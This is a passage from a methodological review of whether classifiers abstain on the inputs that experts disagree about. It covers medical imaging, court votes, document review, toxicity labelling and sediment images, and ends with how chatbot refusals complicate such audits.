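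| Haematologists' verdict | Classifier and label differ | Classifier and label match |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 54.5% | 8.0% |
| Ambiguous | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Label right | 34.9% | 85.6% |

Label errors were nearly seven times as common where the classifier contradicted the label, but ambiguous cells were less than twice as common. So contradiction was a much better sign of a wrong label than of an ambiguous cell. However, the haematologists were not labelling blind, which could have made them more likely to judge a label wrong.

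Even so, most of the wrong labels may be among the matches. If the 8% rate held for all of the roughly 31,500 training images on which the classifier and the label agreed, about 2,500 of those labels would be wrong, compared with the 803 that the haematologists found among the training mismatches. The true number could be quite different, because Gitau and colleagues sampled the matches by class rather than in proportion to how common each class was.

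Rejected and accepted inputs can have the same label-change rate for different reasons. Suppose five experts change an average of 15% of the labels on both rejected and accepted scans. On the accepted scans, the experts agree on every label, and all five change the same 15%. On the rejected scans, they disagree about every label that any of them changes. The classifier has abstained on the scans that divide experts, but the auditor will miss this unless the report also gives pairwise disagreement, which is zero for the accepted scans.

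## Do medical experts disagree more on the inputs a classifier is unsure of?

The liver audit had one radiologist, but larger medical studies often have three or more doctors review each image, so they can show which images experts disagree on. Few of these studies use a classifier that abstains. Instead, the researchers calculate the classifier's uncertainty for every image and check whether doctors disagree more as it rises. Any uncertainty threshold would split the images into rejected inputs above it and a control arm below it.

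Doctors tend to disagree more, sometimes much more, on images a classifier is unsure of. But they have no trouble with many of these images, and part of the relationship may exist only because healthy tissue is easy for both doctors and classifiers to identify.

### Referring uncertain photographs of the retina

Much of the early work used retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to separate healthy retinas from diseased ones and tested them on 53,576 photographs from a public collection. They measured uncertainty by *Monte Carlo dropout*, in which the network classifies the same photograph many times with a random selection of its units switched off each time. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the resulting probabilities.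 The network correctly called one photograph healthy, with an average probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly called another diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

Wrong answers generally had higher uncertainty. When Leibig and colleagues withheld the most uncertain 20% of the photographs, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with 87% overall. Accuracy on the withheld photographs must therefore have been about 75%, since 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%. This supports the first of the three claims, that the classifier would have erred, but only for the group as a whole, because the network classified about three-quarters of the withheld photographs correctly.

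The result also depended on how they measured uncertainty. When they used the network's ordinary class probabilities, treating a probability near one half as uncertain, withholding up to about 30% of photographs gave worse results for detecting mild disease than withholding photographs at random. Auditing one uncertainty score therefore doesn't validate another, even if both come from similar networks.

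Leibig and colleagues tested whether the network's uncertainty resembled a doctor's by comparing the labels of each patient's two eyes, without having anyone re-read the withheld photographs. They counted a patient as ambiguous if one eye was labelled healthy and the other diseased. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the withheld photographs came from ambiguous patients, compared with about 8% of the retained photographs.

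This is weak evidence about doctors' doubts, because a doctor can be sure that one eye is healthy and the other diseased. Patients with disease in only one eye are probably at an early stage more often than patients with disease in both. Early disease lies near the network's boundary between healthy and diseased, so the network could be uncertain about these patients even if doctors read both eyes easily. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the uncertain photographs overlap with those that people find ungradable or have labelled wrongly.

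Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*, report that experienced physicians also found the network's uncertain cases difficult to evaluate. They measured uncertainty by *test-time augmentation*, in which the network classifies several altered copies of the same photograph and the spread of its answers is the uncertainty. Their finding is closer to the makers' usual claim about hard cases, but finding an image difficult is different from disagreeing about it. Two doctors can both struggle with a faint lesion and still give it the same grade, or can confidently give different grades.

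Researchers at that time were mostly interested in whether uncertainty predicted a model's errors. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, reviewed 30 studies, 24 of which used images. Their summary table lists each model's performance and its method of computing uncertainty (most often Monte Carlo dropout), but has no column for experts' opinions of the uncertain cases.

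Some of the 30 studies used *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of classes rather than one. A calibration step makes the sets just large enough to contain the correct label in a chosen share of cases, such as 80%. A set with two or more classes works as an abstention. In one of the studies, on chemical toxicity, the method gave a single label for about 90% of inputs at 80% confidence. The guarantee that the sets will contain the correct label at the chosen rate is attractive in medicine, but like selective risk, it concerns only the labels in the dataset.

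### Predicting which photographs divide doctors

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, compared models' uncertainty with disagreement between doctors who had graded the same retinal photographs. Most photographs in their main dataset had one to three grades, each on a five-step scale. On more than 20% of the photographs, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist. The models' scores cannot have influenced the doctors, because the models learned from grades the doctors had already given.

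They compared two ways of predicting disagreement. The first is to train a classifier to predict how doctors' grades will be distributed, and then measure the spread of that prediction. If the classifier gives "mild" and "moderate" a probability of 50% each, the photograph gets a high uncertainty score. The second is to train a model to predict disagreement directly, so that it outputs a disagreement score rather than a grade.

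Both kinds of model then scored photographs of new patients, which the researchers had divided into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. The researchers measured disagreement by the chance that two grades differ and, separately, by the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences.

| | Basic classifier | Improved classifier | Best model trained on disagreement |
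|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two grades differ | 73.4% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Variance of the grades | 70.6% | 70.6% | 74.8% |

For an audit of abstentions, the two classifier columns matter most, because a typical abstaining classifier has never been near data on disagreement. The improved classifier had a recalibrated final stage, which the researchers trained only on photographs with several grades. On the first measure, this improved the AUC by 3.2 points, and switching to a model trained on disagreement added only another 1.5. (Raghu and colleagues also prove that the second approach has an advantage when doctors know things about the patient that the model does not.)

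With only two or three grades per photograph, even a perfect model would have an AUC well below 100%, so the models' 76.6% may be closer to the best possible AUC than it looks. Suppose two doctors would disagree 50% of the time on half the photographs (the contested ones) and 10% of the time on the rest (the clear ones). If each photograph has two grades, many contested ones will show no disagreement, and some clear ones will. A model that perfectly separated contested photographs from clear ones would then have an AUC of about 74%. The real dataset has a different mix of photographs, so its best possible AUC could be higher or lower.

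A second test used a smaller set of photographs with much better labels. Most had more than ten grades, many from specialists, and three doctors had also agreed on a consensus grade through discussion. Raghu and colleagues tested whether the models could identify photographs on which most of the individual doctors disagreed with the consensus. The classifiers had AUCs of 77.9% to 79.0%, and the models trained on disagreement had AUCs of 79.8% to 81.0%.

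They also ranked these photographs by how far the individual grades were from the consensus, and compared this ranking with each model's ranking by uncertainty. As a benchmark, they made other rankings using the grades of only a few randomly chosen doctors.

| Source of the ranking | Rank correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| Two doctors | 0.460 |
| Three doctors | 0.585 |
| Four doctors | 0.641 |
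| Classifiers | 0.638 to 0.660 |
| Models trained on disagreement | 0.665 to 0.682 |
| Five doctors | 0.676 |
| Six doctors | 0.728 |

The classifiers thus did about as well as four doctors, and the models trained on disagreement did about as well as five. This is impressive because the comparison favours the doctors. Their rankings used the consensus grade, which the models did not have, and their own grades also helped determine the full ranking.

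These results support the second claim, that experts disagree about the inputs a classifier is unsure of. They give less support to the third, that the input does not determine the label. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs whose consensus grade was "no disease". Every doctor had given the first that grade, but their grades for the second varied widely. If the consensus is right, the second photograph contained enough information to grade it, and some doctors misread it. Krause and colleagues found many such misreadings among general ophthalmologists.

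Researchers have since trained models to predict disagreement in other specialties. One was trained on *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays with 2 to 36 independent readers each. It predicted that readers would disagree about oedema (fluid in the lungs) 36.9% of the time, and they disagreed 35.1% of the time. For consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, the figures were 34.7% and 32.7%. These are averages over many images, so they don't show whether the model can identify which X-rays divide radiologists. A model that predicted 35% for every X-ray would match the averages about as well.

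Another approach builds experts' doubts into the classifier's uncertainty from the start. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses labels in which experts state their own confidence, on tasks that include detecting clumped blood cells and outlining nodules in lung scans. An auditor should find out whether a classifier was trained in a similar way. If it was, abstaining on cases that experts find hard would be the intended result of training, and would be no reason to expect the same of an ordinary classifier.

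### Three pathologists and 114 slides

The strongest recent evidence comes from lung cancer. Doctors choose which patients to treat with the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab partly by the share of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1. A pathologist estimates this share from a stained slide, and 1% and 50% are important cutoffs for treatment. Xu, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage*, had three pathologists score each of 154 slides. The pathologists could not see each other's scores, the model's output or their own earlier scores for the same case.

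The model consists of 15 separately trained networks, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of their estimates. For the 114 slides that none of the networks had trained on, Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 between uncertainty and disagreement among the pathologists. The correlation would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and 0 if they were unrelated. With 114 slides, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

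Suppose a laboratory refers the most uncertain 15% of slides (17 of the 114) to a pathologist, as Xu and colleagues propose. If uncertainty and disagreement both followed bell curves with this correlation, about half of the referred slides would be among the 15% on which pathologists disagreed most, compared with 15% if slides were referred at random. Fewer than one in ten of the referred slides would have below-average disagreement. But the laboratory would report the model's result for nearly half of the most disputed slides without referring them.

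Xu and colleagues also compared the model and each pathologist with the mean score of the other two pathologists. After they set aside the most uncertain 15% of slides, the average difference fell for both the model and the pathologists. So the pathologists agreed better on the slides the model kept. The liver audit lacked this comparison between rejected and accepted inputs.

However, much of this relationship could come from the level of the score. Nearly half of the 154 slides had a score below 1%. When a slide has almost no stained tumour cells, all 15 networks and all three pathologists will give an estimate near zero. At 40%, the networks have more room to differ from each other, and so do the pathologists. Suppose half the slides have almost no staining, and the networks agree with each other more closely on every one of these than on any slide in the other half, as do the pathologists.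 Then the rank correlation between the networks' uncertainty and the pathologists' disagreement would be 0.75 over all the slides, even if the two were unrelated within each half.

Real slides are unlikely to divide so cleanly into two halves, but this invented case gives a higher correlation than the real one. A correlation calculated among slides with similar scores would show how much of the 0.71 comes from something beyond the amount of staining. This matters more for the claim that the model detects difficulty than for a laboratory that only wants the disputed slides to reach a pathologist, because a pathologist can see at a glance whether a slide is nearly unstained.

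Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) counts how often five radiologists agreed when reading 500 of them. All five agreed that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was absent on 200 X-rays and present on only 32, partly because most of the patients presumably did not have it. Still, a classifier that accepted only X-rays with no sign of atelectasis would accept many on which radiologists are unanimous, without having learned anything about what makes a sign doubtful.

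In the lung cancer study, the model's uncertainty correlated slightly more strongly with its error (0.77) than with the pathologists' disagreement. The two correlations are related because Xu and colleagues measured error against the mean of the three pathologists' scores. If the pathologists give a slide 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30%. A model that answers 20% has an error of 10 points, even though it matches one pathologist exactly. Disputed slides will therefore tend to show larger errors even when the model's estimate is sound.

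Two details of the method could also have affected how much the pathologists disagreed. They had a second slide with a general tissue stain, which the model did not use and which may have helped them agree on slides that were ambiguous to the model. One pathologist also corrected three scores after a check of slides on which the three differed widely. This check could only reduce disagreement, since nobody re-examined the slides on which all three agreed. But three changes out of 462 scores can't have had much effect, and Xu and colleagues also give results with the original scores.

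### One physician's doubts

When only one expert is available, researchers sometimes ask how confident that expert is. One example, on cancer that had spread to the bones, is *Uncertainty quantification via localized gradients for deep learning-based medical image assessments* (Schott, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2024). A nuclear medicine physician outlined 1,833 lesions on 37 scans and rated each on a five-point scale, from definitely malignant through "equivocal" to definitely benign. The ratings therefore also cover lesions the network was confident about.

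Schott and colleagues proposed a new uncertainty score, which measures how much small changes to what the network has learned affect its output for a lesion. They report that its AUC for matching the physician's ratings was 16.2% higher than that of scores based on the network's probabilities. The choice of score made a considerable difference, as it did in the retinal work by Leibig and colleagues. But even the better score may match the physician's ratings only loosely.

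An "equivocal" rating is more direct evidence about the third claim than a vote is, but other experts may not share the rater's doubt. Williams and colleagues found this when raters could call brain scans "uncertain". The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,833, since the typical patient had 42 lesions and a physician's doubts about one patient's lesions are probably related.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, also relies on one physician for part of its evidence. The physician reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases, which a panel had already labelled, and agreed with the panel's median label on 6 and with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on 10. With so few cases, the exact 95% intervals for these agreement rates are 12% to 54% and 27% to 73%, so the model may not really agree with the physician more often than the panel does.

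The physician also rated how well GPT-5.4 had described the uncertainty in each case, and gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 every time, including in the ten cases where the two chose different labels. *AcuityBench* infers that the physician and the model saw the same clinical question but answered it differently, perhaps because they had different thresholds for urgency. That is plausible, and it would mean that a model can identify both that a case is uncertain and why. But the test had no easy cases, so a model that found some reason for doubt in every patient would have earned the same ratings. Only a control arm of straightforward cases could show whether GPT-5.4 does this.

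### When a confident classifier contradicts the label

In 2017, Leibig and colleagues predicted that most label errors would be outside the group of photographs the network was uncertain about. If an image is easy but mislabelled, the network should give a confident answer that contradicts the label. A small study of brain scans has since found this pattern.

In *Beyond Performance Metrics*, Schmid, Ospel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the Fazekas score, which rates white patches on a brain scan from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). An experienced radiologist had scored the scans of 424 people. The researchers ran the network 100 times on each test scan with Monte Carlo dropout, and plotted the scans on a map where scans are close together if the network represents them similarly. They then chose 12 scans for a radiologist who had taken no part in the original scoring.

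| How the researchers chose the scans | Scans | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Network confident, but contradicts the label | 4 | 1.75 |
| Network uncertain, near a boundary between scores | 4 | 0.75 |
| Network confident, and agrees with the label | 4 | 0.25 |

The second radiologist changed the scores of the uncertain scans more than those of the scans on which the network confidently agreed with the label. Makers of abstaining classifiers would hope for this result, but it is very weak evidence. If three of the four uncertain scores and one of the four confident ones changed, for example, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time under Fisher's exact test.

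The largest changes were on scans that the classifier would have accepted. An average change of 1.75 points on a four-value scale is unlikely to come from borderline judgements, so some of the original scores were probably mistakes. The two radiologists might also have applied the scale differently, though that would more naturally shift many scores by one point. If a control arm includes many scans like these four, its label-change rate will rise, and the classifier's abstentions will look less meaningful than they are.

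Gitau and colleagues, who studied white blood cells, likewise found that contradiction was a better sign of a wrong label than of an ambiguous cell. They also recorded each image's *margin*, the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. These data would allow a direct test of Leibig and colleagues' prediction. If it is right, margins should be small for the cells that haematologists called ambiguous and large for the mislabelled ones.

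*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compares dermatologists' answers on skin images that neural networks had misclassified with their answers on a control group. The dermatologists were less accurate on the misclassified images, and missed every case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among them. The paper attributes this mainly to the intrinsic difficulty of the images.

The control group makes this a better design than re-reading only the errors, but an image on which every network contradicts the label is more likely than most to be mislabelled. Dermatologists who diagnose a mislabelled image correctly will appear to be wrong. The paper mentions images labelled as melanoma that most dermatologists diagnosed as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. Either these were melanomas that looked like actinic keratosis, or the labels were wrong.

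A biopsy would distinguish the two. If it confirmed melanoma, the case would resemble the earlier example of a lump that looked benign to every radiologist, and would support the third claim even if the experts all agreed. But we would still learn little about abstentions, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. To connect the result with uncertainty, researchers would also need to show that the networks had low confidence on these images.

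### Which studies carry the most weight?

The table lists the studies most directly relevant to uncertainty, in rough order of strength. The main criterion is whether several experts labelled both confident and uncertain inputs without seeing the model's output, and the second is sample size.

| Study | What it compared with uncertainty | Main result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Spread of three blinded pathologists' scores on 114 slides | Rank correlation of 0.71 | Experts disagree |
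| Raghu and colleagues | Disagreement between doctors' grades of retinal photographs | AUC of 76.6% for a classifier | Experts disagree |
| Schmid and colleagues | One new radiologist's scores for 12 brain scans | Average change of 0.75 on uncertain scans and 0.25 on confident ones that matched the label | Experts disagree, very weakly |
| Schott and colleagues | One physician's confidence about 1,833 bone lesions | AUC 16.2% higher for a new score than for older ones | The input does not settle the label, weakly |
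| Ayhan and colleagues | Physicians' experience of uncertain retinal photographs | Physicians also found them difficult | None directly, since difficulty is not disagreement |
| Leibig and colleagues | Original labels, and the label of the other eye | About 75% accuracy on the withheld fifth, 90% on the rest | The classifier would have erred |

Leibig and colleagues come last only because they had no second reading. Their evidence for the first claim is the best in the table, with more than 50,000 test photographs and a comparison with random referral.

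The ranking of the top two studies was close. Raghu and colleagues had far more doctors' grades to work with, and they used an adjudicated set to test whether the models' uncertainty also predicted departures from a carefully settled answer. Xu and colleagues had the same three doctors read every slide under the same blinded conditions, so differences between slides cannot come from different doctors having read them. With a changing group of doctors, a photograph may show high disagreement because one of its few readers was unusually strict.

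A classifier could do well on all of the comparisons in both studies by being confident about healthy patients and uncertain about everyone else. Disease grades and staining scores run from none to severe, and experts agree most at the bottom of the scale, where most screening patients are. About 73% of the photographs in the retinal collection that Leibig and colleagues used showed no sign of disease. Adding more expert readers would not fix this limitation, but balancing the rejected and accepted inputs by original label would.

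## Does the match hold outside medicine?

A court decides whether a government violated somebody's rights, a group of readers decides whether a comment is toxic, and a few specialists decide whether frost disturbed the floor of a prehistoric cave. Those decisions are the labels, and no separate test can show whether they are right. In medicine, a biopsy or the later course of an illness can sometimes show which doctor was right.

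A classifier's uncertainty also tends to match people's disagreement less closely outside medicine. In studies of emotional language, hate speech and toxic comments, the correlations for ordinary classifiers are below 0.3, compared with 0.71 in the lung cancer study.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights record how the judges voted, which makes them a rare public source of expert disagreement. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the votes on 17,604 allegations that a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges split on only about 7% of them. A single judge dissented in about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers.

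The researchers trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the court found a violation. They tested it on 1,463 unanimous votes and 112 split ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the model found with the share of its predicted violations that were correct. The average F1 score was 69% on the unanimous votes and 54% on the split ones.

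They also measured how difficult each allegation was for the model:

difficulty score = log₂(probability of the court's decision with the facts / probability without them).

A score of 1 means the facts doubled the probability the model gave to the court's actual decision, so a low score means a difficult case. The average was 0.77 for unanimous votes and −0.12 for split ones, where the facts slightly lowered that probability on average.

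This supports the claim that a classifier errs more often where experts disagree. It doesn't show that the classifier would abstain there, because calculating this score requires knowing the court's decision. A model that gives the wrong answer with 99% confidence gets a very low score, but it would not abstain.

LegalBERT was overconfident about the split votes. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If six of seven judges find a violation and the model's probability is 99%, the distance is 13 percentage points. The average distance was 25 points on unanimous votes and 41 on split ones.

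They then tried temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that pulls every probability towards 50%. The distance on split votes fell to 28 points, but on unanimous votes it rose from 25 to 37. The scaled model was closer to the split votes because it was less confident about everything. A model that always output 50% would do about as well on those votes. It would be 36 points away from a 6–1 vote, 21 from a 5–2 vote and 7 from a 4–3 vote, which averages 24 to 30 points if 60% of the split votes are 6–1.

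Among the split votes, the difficulty score was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided, with a correlation of −0.07. The 95% interval, about −0.25 to 0.12, excludes a strong relationship. But most of these votes had only one dissenter, so there was little variation for the score to match.

The reasons for the splits suggest that more careful reading would not have removed them. Judges divided more evenly when the state had a high democracy score or the applicant was vulnerable. (For vulnerable applicants, the reported p-value is 0.006, but the reported t-value of −1.89 normally corresponds to about 0.06.) The Convention does not define vulnerability, and the judges do not explain how they recognise it, so two judges can agree on every fact and still vote differently. This is close to a case where the input does not settle the label, but here the court's rules settle it, because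 a 4–3 vote establishes a violation just as a 7–0 vote does.

### Do lawyers disagree because documents are ambiguous?

Other legal disagreements have a more ordinary explanation. In a civil lawsuit, one side can request documents from the other, and reviewers decide which documents in a large collection are "responsive" to the request. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) cites an earlier study of seven separate reviews of the same collection, in which any two reviews agreed on 66% to 85% of the documents. Some people in the field had concluded from such figures that responsiveness is a matter of opinion.

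Grossman and Cormack tested this with documents from a 2009 research exercise, in which law students and contract lawyers labelled about 49,000 documents against seven mock requests. Participating teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer for each request decided the appeals. The teams appealed against about 6% of the labels and won 89% of the time.

For each request and each direction of change, one of the two researchers re-read up to 50 documents whose labels the senior lawyer had overturned. The researcher judged each one clearly responsive, clearly not responsive, or arguable. They had expected most to be arguable.

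| Senior lawyer changed the label to | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

One request was for documents about the destruction of evidence. A message containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" was clearly not responsive, because the writer meant it figuratively. A message about deleting spare copies of a credit list was arguable, because it is unclear whether deleting a duplicate counts as destruction.

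The sample contained only successful appeals, which could make arguable documents look rarer than they are. A team that appeals against a clear mistake should nearly always win, but an appeal over an arguable document might fail half the time. Doubling the number of arguable documents to allow for this would still bring them to only about 9% of all appeals.

A bigger problem is that the researchers disagreed on which documents were arguable. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests, so Cormack re-read the sample for that request. He contradicted her on one document and called nine others arguable. She then re-read those ten in random order, without seeing the earlier decisions. She repeated her original answer on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. Only one of the ten was arguable to both. The brain-scan raters also had trouble agreeing on which scans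 were "uncertain".

This re-reading is a very small blind audit with the same weaknesses as the liver audit. One expert checked her own answers. She reversed three of ten, which gives an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the reversal rate. She did not re-read any documents on which Cormack had agreed with her, so we don't know how often she would have reversed her answers on those.

The main result still matters for abstentions, although no classifier abstained in the study. If a classifier rejected exactly the documents that reviewers label differently, most of them might be clear documents that somebody had misread, but its makers would be tempted to call them ambiguous. Grossman and Cormack illustrate this with a game in which eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, had to pick out which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Without a ruler, their accuracy ranged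 from 48% to 96%, and some pairs agreed on only 12% of the Ts. Yet every T had a correct answer, because its height and width differed by more than 5%.

### Emotions, film reviews and hate speech

No measurement or written guideline can settle whether a sentence expresses annoyance or disapproval. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) compares classifiers' uncertainty with readers' disagreement in three collections of text. It measures both by entropy, which is how widely the classifiers' probabilities or the readers' votes spread over the classes.

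The figures in the table are correlations between uncertainty and disagreement. The classifiers learned only from the majority label for each text, except in the last row. A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks.

| Source of the uncertainty score | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class probabilities | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
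| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Classifier trained on all the readers' votes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

As with the retinal photographs, the match is weak partly because each text had few readers. The texts about emotions had an average of 2.8 readers each, those about hate speech 3.1 and the film reviews 5.6. Suppose three readers label each text, and readers in general are evenly divided on half the texts and divided 95% to 5% on the rest. Even a score that perfectly separated the two groups would then have a correlation of only about 0.61 with whether the three readers disagreed. But 0.2 is far below that, and the last row of the table shows that a better match was possible with the same few readers.

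The scores would have little practical use for finding disputed texts. When Alies and colleagues used them to sort texts into ambiguous and unambiguous, the deep ensemble was wrong on about 41% of texts, compared with 51% for random sorting. On the film reviews, it was wrong on 40%, compared with 43% if every review had been labelled unambiguous.

The methods also selected different texts. For one classifier, the researchers used each of three methods to list the 100 film reviews with the highest uncertainty. Only 18 reviews were on all three lists, so an audit of one method would be weak evidence about the others.

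Comparing whole classes instead of individual texts makes the match look closer. The five pairs of emotions that readers most often assigned to the same text, such as "neutral" and "approval", were all among the six pairs that the classifier most often confused. This shows that readers and the classifier have trouble with the same distinctions, but the low correlations show that they often have trouble with different texts.

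### Sending toxic comments to a moderator

A website can also predict disagreement directly and use the prediction to decide which comments a person should check. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system that refers a comment to a moderator in either of two cases. The first is when the label is uncertain, meaning that conformal prediction can exclude neither "toxic" nor "not toxic" at 90% confidence. The second is when the system predicts that readers would disagree by more than an amount the moderator has chosen.

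If a is the share of readers who call a comment toxic, the researchers define disagreement as

d = 1 − 2 · |a − 0.5|.

This score is 0 if all readers agree, 1 if they are evenly divided, and 0.6 if seven out of ten call the comment toxic. The researchers used only comments with at least ten readers, and most of these scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

For an ordinary toxicity classifier, the correlation between referring a comment for uncertainty and disagreement among readers was 0.28. The classifier would have misclassified about 41% of the comments it referred and labelled the rest correctly. Even these errors depend partly on how the correct label is defined. If six of ten readers call a comment toxic, its label is "toxic", and a classifier that answers "not toxic" is counted as wrong even though it agrees with four of them.

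Using uncertainty alone, the system could find at most about 45% of the comments that readers disagreed about. In one version, adding the prediction of disagreement raised this to 85%, but the system then also flagged 56% of the comments that readers agreed on. The correlation with disagreement rose to about 0.46. Villate-Castillo and colleagues obtained this improvement by training the system on disagreement, so it doesn't show whether a classifier without that training abstains on the comments that divide people.

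### Fourteen images of ancient frost

A study of archaeological sediments found a correlation in the opposite direction. Repeated freezing and thawing leaves patterns in soil, such as small rounded grains or flat plates, which specialists look for under a microscope to learn about past climates. In *Automated detection of freeze-thaw signatures in archaeological sediments using deep learning*, Kouki, Li and Aldeias (2026) trained five neural networks to recognise these patterns in images. They then asked 19 specialists to classify 14 of the images.

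One of the networks used Monte Carlo dropout to measure its uncertainty. This uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.50 with how difficult specialists found each image, so the network tended to be more certain about the images that specialists found harder. With 14 images, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to just above zero. The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but it would be surprising if the true correlation for images chosen this way were strongly positive.

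The way the researchers chose the images could have produced a negative correlation by itself. They looked for images that early versions of the networks had often misclassified, and for images whose labels had needed long discussion. Suppose that 50 of 100 images are hard for the network and 50 are hard for specialists, and that the two are unrelated. About 25 images would then be easy for both. If the researchers left those out, difficulty for the network and difficulty for specialists would be negatively correlated in the remaining 75, because every image that was easy for the network would be hard for specialists.

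| | Hard for specialists | Easy for specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for the network | 25 | 25 |
| Easy for the network | 25 | 25 (left out) |

If the researchers leave out the 25 images easy for both, specialists will struggle with half the images that are hard for the network and with every remaining image that is easy for it, so images that are hard for one will seem more likely to be easy for the other. We can't tell how strong this effect was in the real study, partly because a network can misclassify an image without being uncertain about it.

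Kouki and colleagues offer another explanation. Burrowing animals can produce grains much like those from frost, so a specialist may see the pattern clearly and still doubt its cause. The network's uncertainty is low if the image resembles its training images, whatever made the pattern. Specialists also normally adjust the lighting and magnification, and they know where the sample came from, but here they had only a cropped still image. Their doubts may therefore show that the image alone is not enough to decide the label, and the network's uncertainty score did not reflect this.

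A second comparison in the same study suggests a match. The specialists judged whether the features in nine other images were visible enough to classify, and a majority said no for four of them. All five networks were less confident on average about those four than about the images with visible features. The network with dropout had an average confidence of 0.52 for the four, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.86 for the visible images. With only four such images here and 14 in the first comparison, the study can neither establish a match nor rule one out.

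### "I am unsure", a refusal and a low probability

The text classifiers in these studies are small language models from 2018 to 2020, each trained for one task. The weak correlations may not hold for the much larger models behind current chatbots, which people also use to classify text and grade answers. Xu and colleagues left such models out of the court study because researchers had no widely accepted way to measure their calibration, meaning how well their probabilities match how often they are right.

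Chatbots also complicate an audit because they can fail to give a label for reasons unrelated to how hard the input is. Suppose a website uses a chatbot to sort comments into "threat" and "not a threat".

| Comment | What the chatbot returns | Does this bear on difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll regret this." | "Threat", with a probability of 55% | Yes, as a score |
| "I'll kill you, haha." | "I am unsure whether this is a joke." | Yes, as a statement in words |
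| An explicit death threat containing a racial slur | "I can't help with this content." | No |

Abstentions based on low probability are the easiest to audit if the developer releases the probability of each label, because the auditor can then set a threshold as for any other classifier. The probability may be a poor guide to difficulty, but the audit can measure how closely the two are related.

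A chatbot's statement that it is unsure is also testable, but it is harder to test because how often it appears depends on the instructions. Telling the chatbot to answer "unsure" if it has any doubt will normally produce more such statements than demanding a label. The auditor therefore has to fix the prompt as well as the model before the audit. The chatbot's wording also need not match its probabilities, since it can answer "threat" without qualification when the probability is only 55%. The auditor could get a rough score by running each comment 20 times and counting the "unsure" answers, then compare comments that always produce them with those that seldom do. The auditor also needs easy inputs, which AcuityBench lacked, to check that the chatbot doesn't express doubt about everything.

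A refusal on policy grounds is different because it follows from the developer's rules about what the chatbot may discuss. The explicit death threat may be the easiest comment in the collection to label. If experts re-label it and all agree with the original label, their agreement doesn't show that the chatbot misjudged the comment's difficulty, because the refusal wasn't based on difficulty.

Counting refusals as abstentions can hide a real match. Suppose that a chatbot gives no label for 100 comments. It expresses doubt about 40 of them, and experts change the labels on 40% of these. It refuses the other 60 on policy grounds, and experts change the labels on 5% of those. The label-change rate for all 100 is

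0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%.

If the label-change rate for accepted comments is 15%, the chatbot's abstentions look only slightly harder than the rest, although the comments it expressed doubt about are much harder. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the chatbot recognises difficult comments when it is only avoiding a subject. This could happen if a developer's rules cover political abuse and people often disagree about political abuse, because the refused comments will then have a high label-change rate.

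A chatbot that replies "I'm not able to judge this" may be unsure of the label, or it may be following a rule against judging the subject. To find out which, the auditor can give it comments with obvious labels, some on sensitive subjects and some on ordinary ones. If it answers nearly all the ordinary comments but declines many of the sensitive ones, the subject is the likely reason. The auditor can then add ambiguous comments on ordinary subjects to see whether it also abstains because of difficulty. The audit report should count refusals separately and exclude them from the label-change rate for uncertain inputs.

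### Who is the expert, and what is the correct label?

A doctor who re-labels a scan is usually trying to decide whether the patient has the disease, as the first doctor was. Outside medicine, the expert who re-labels an input may be answering a different question from the original labeller.

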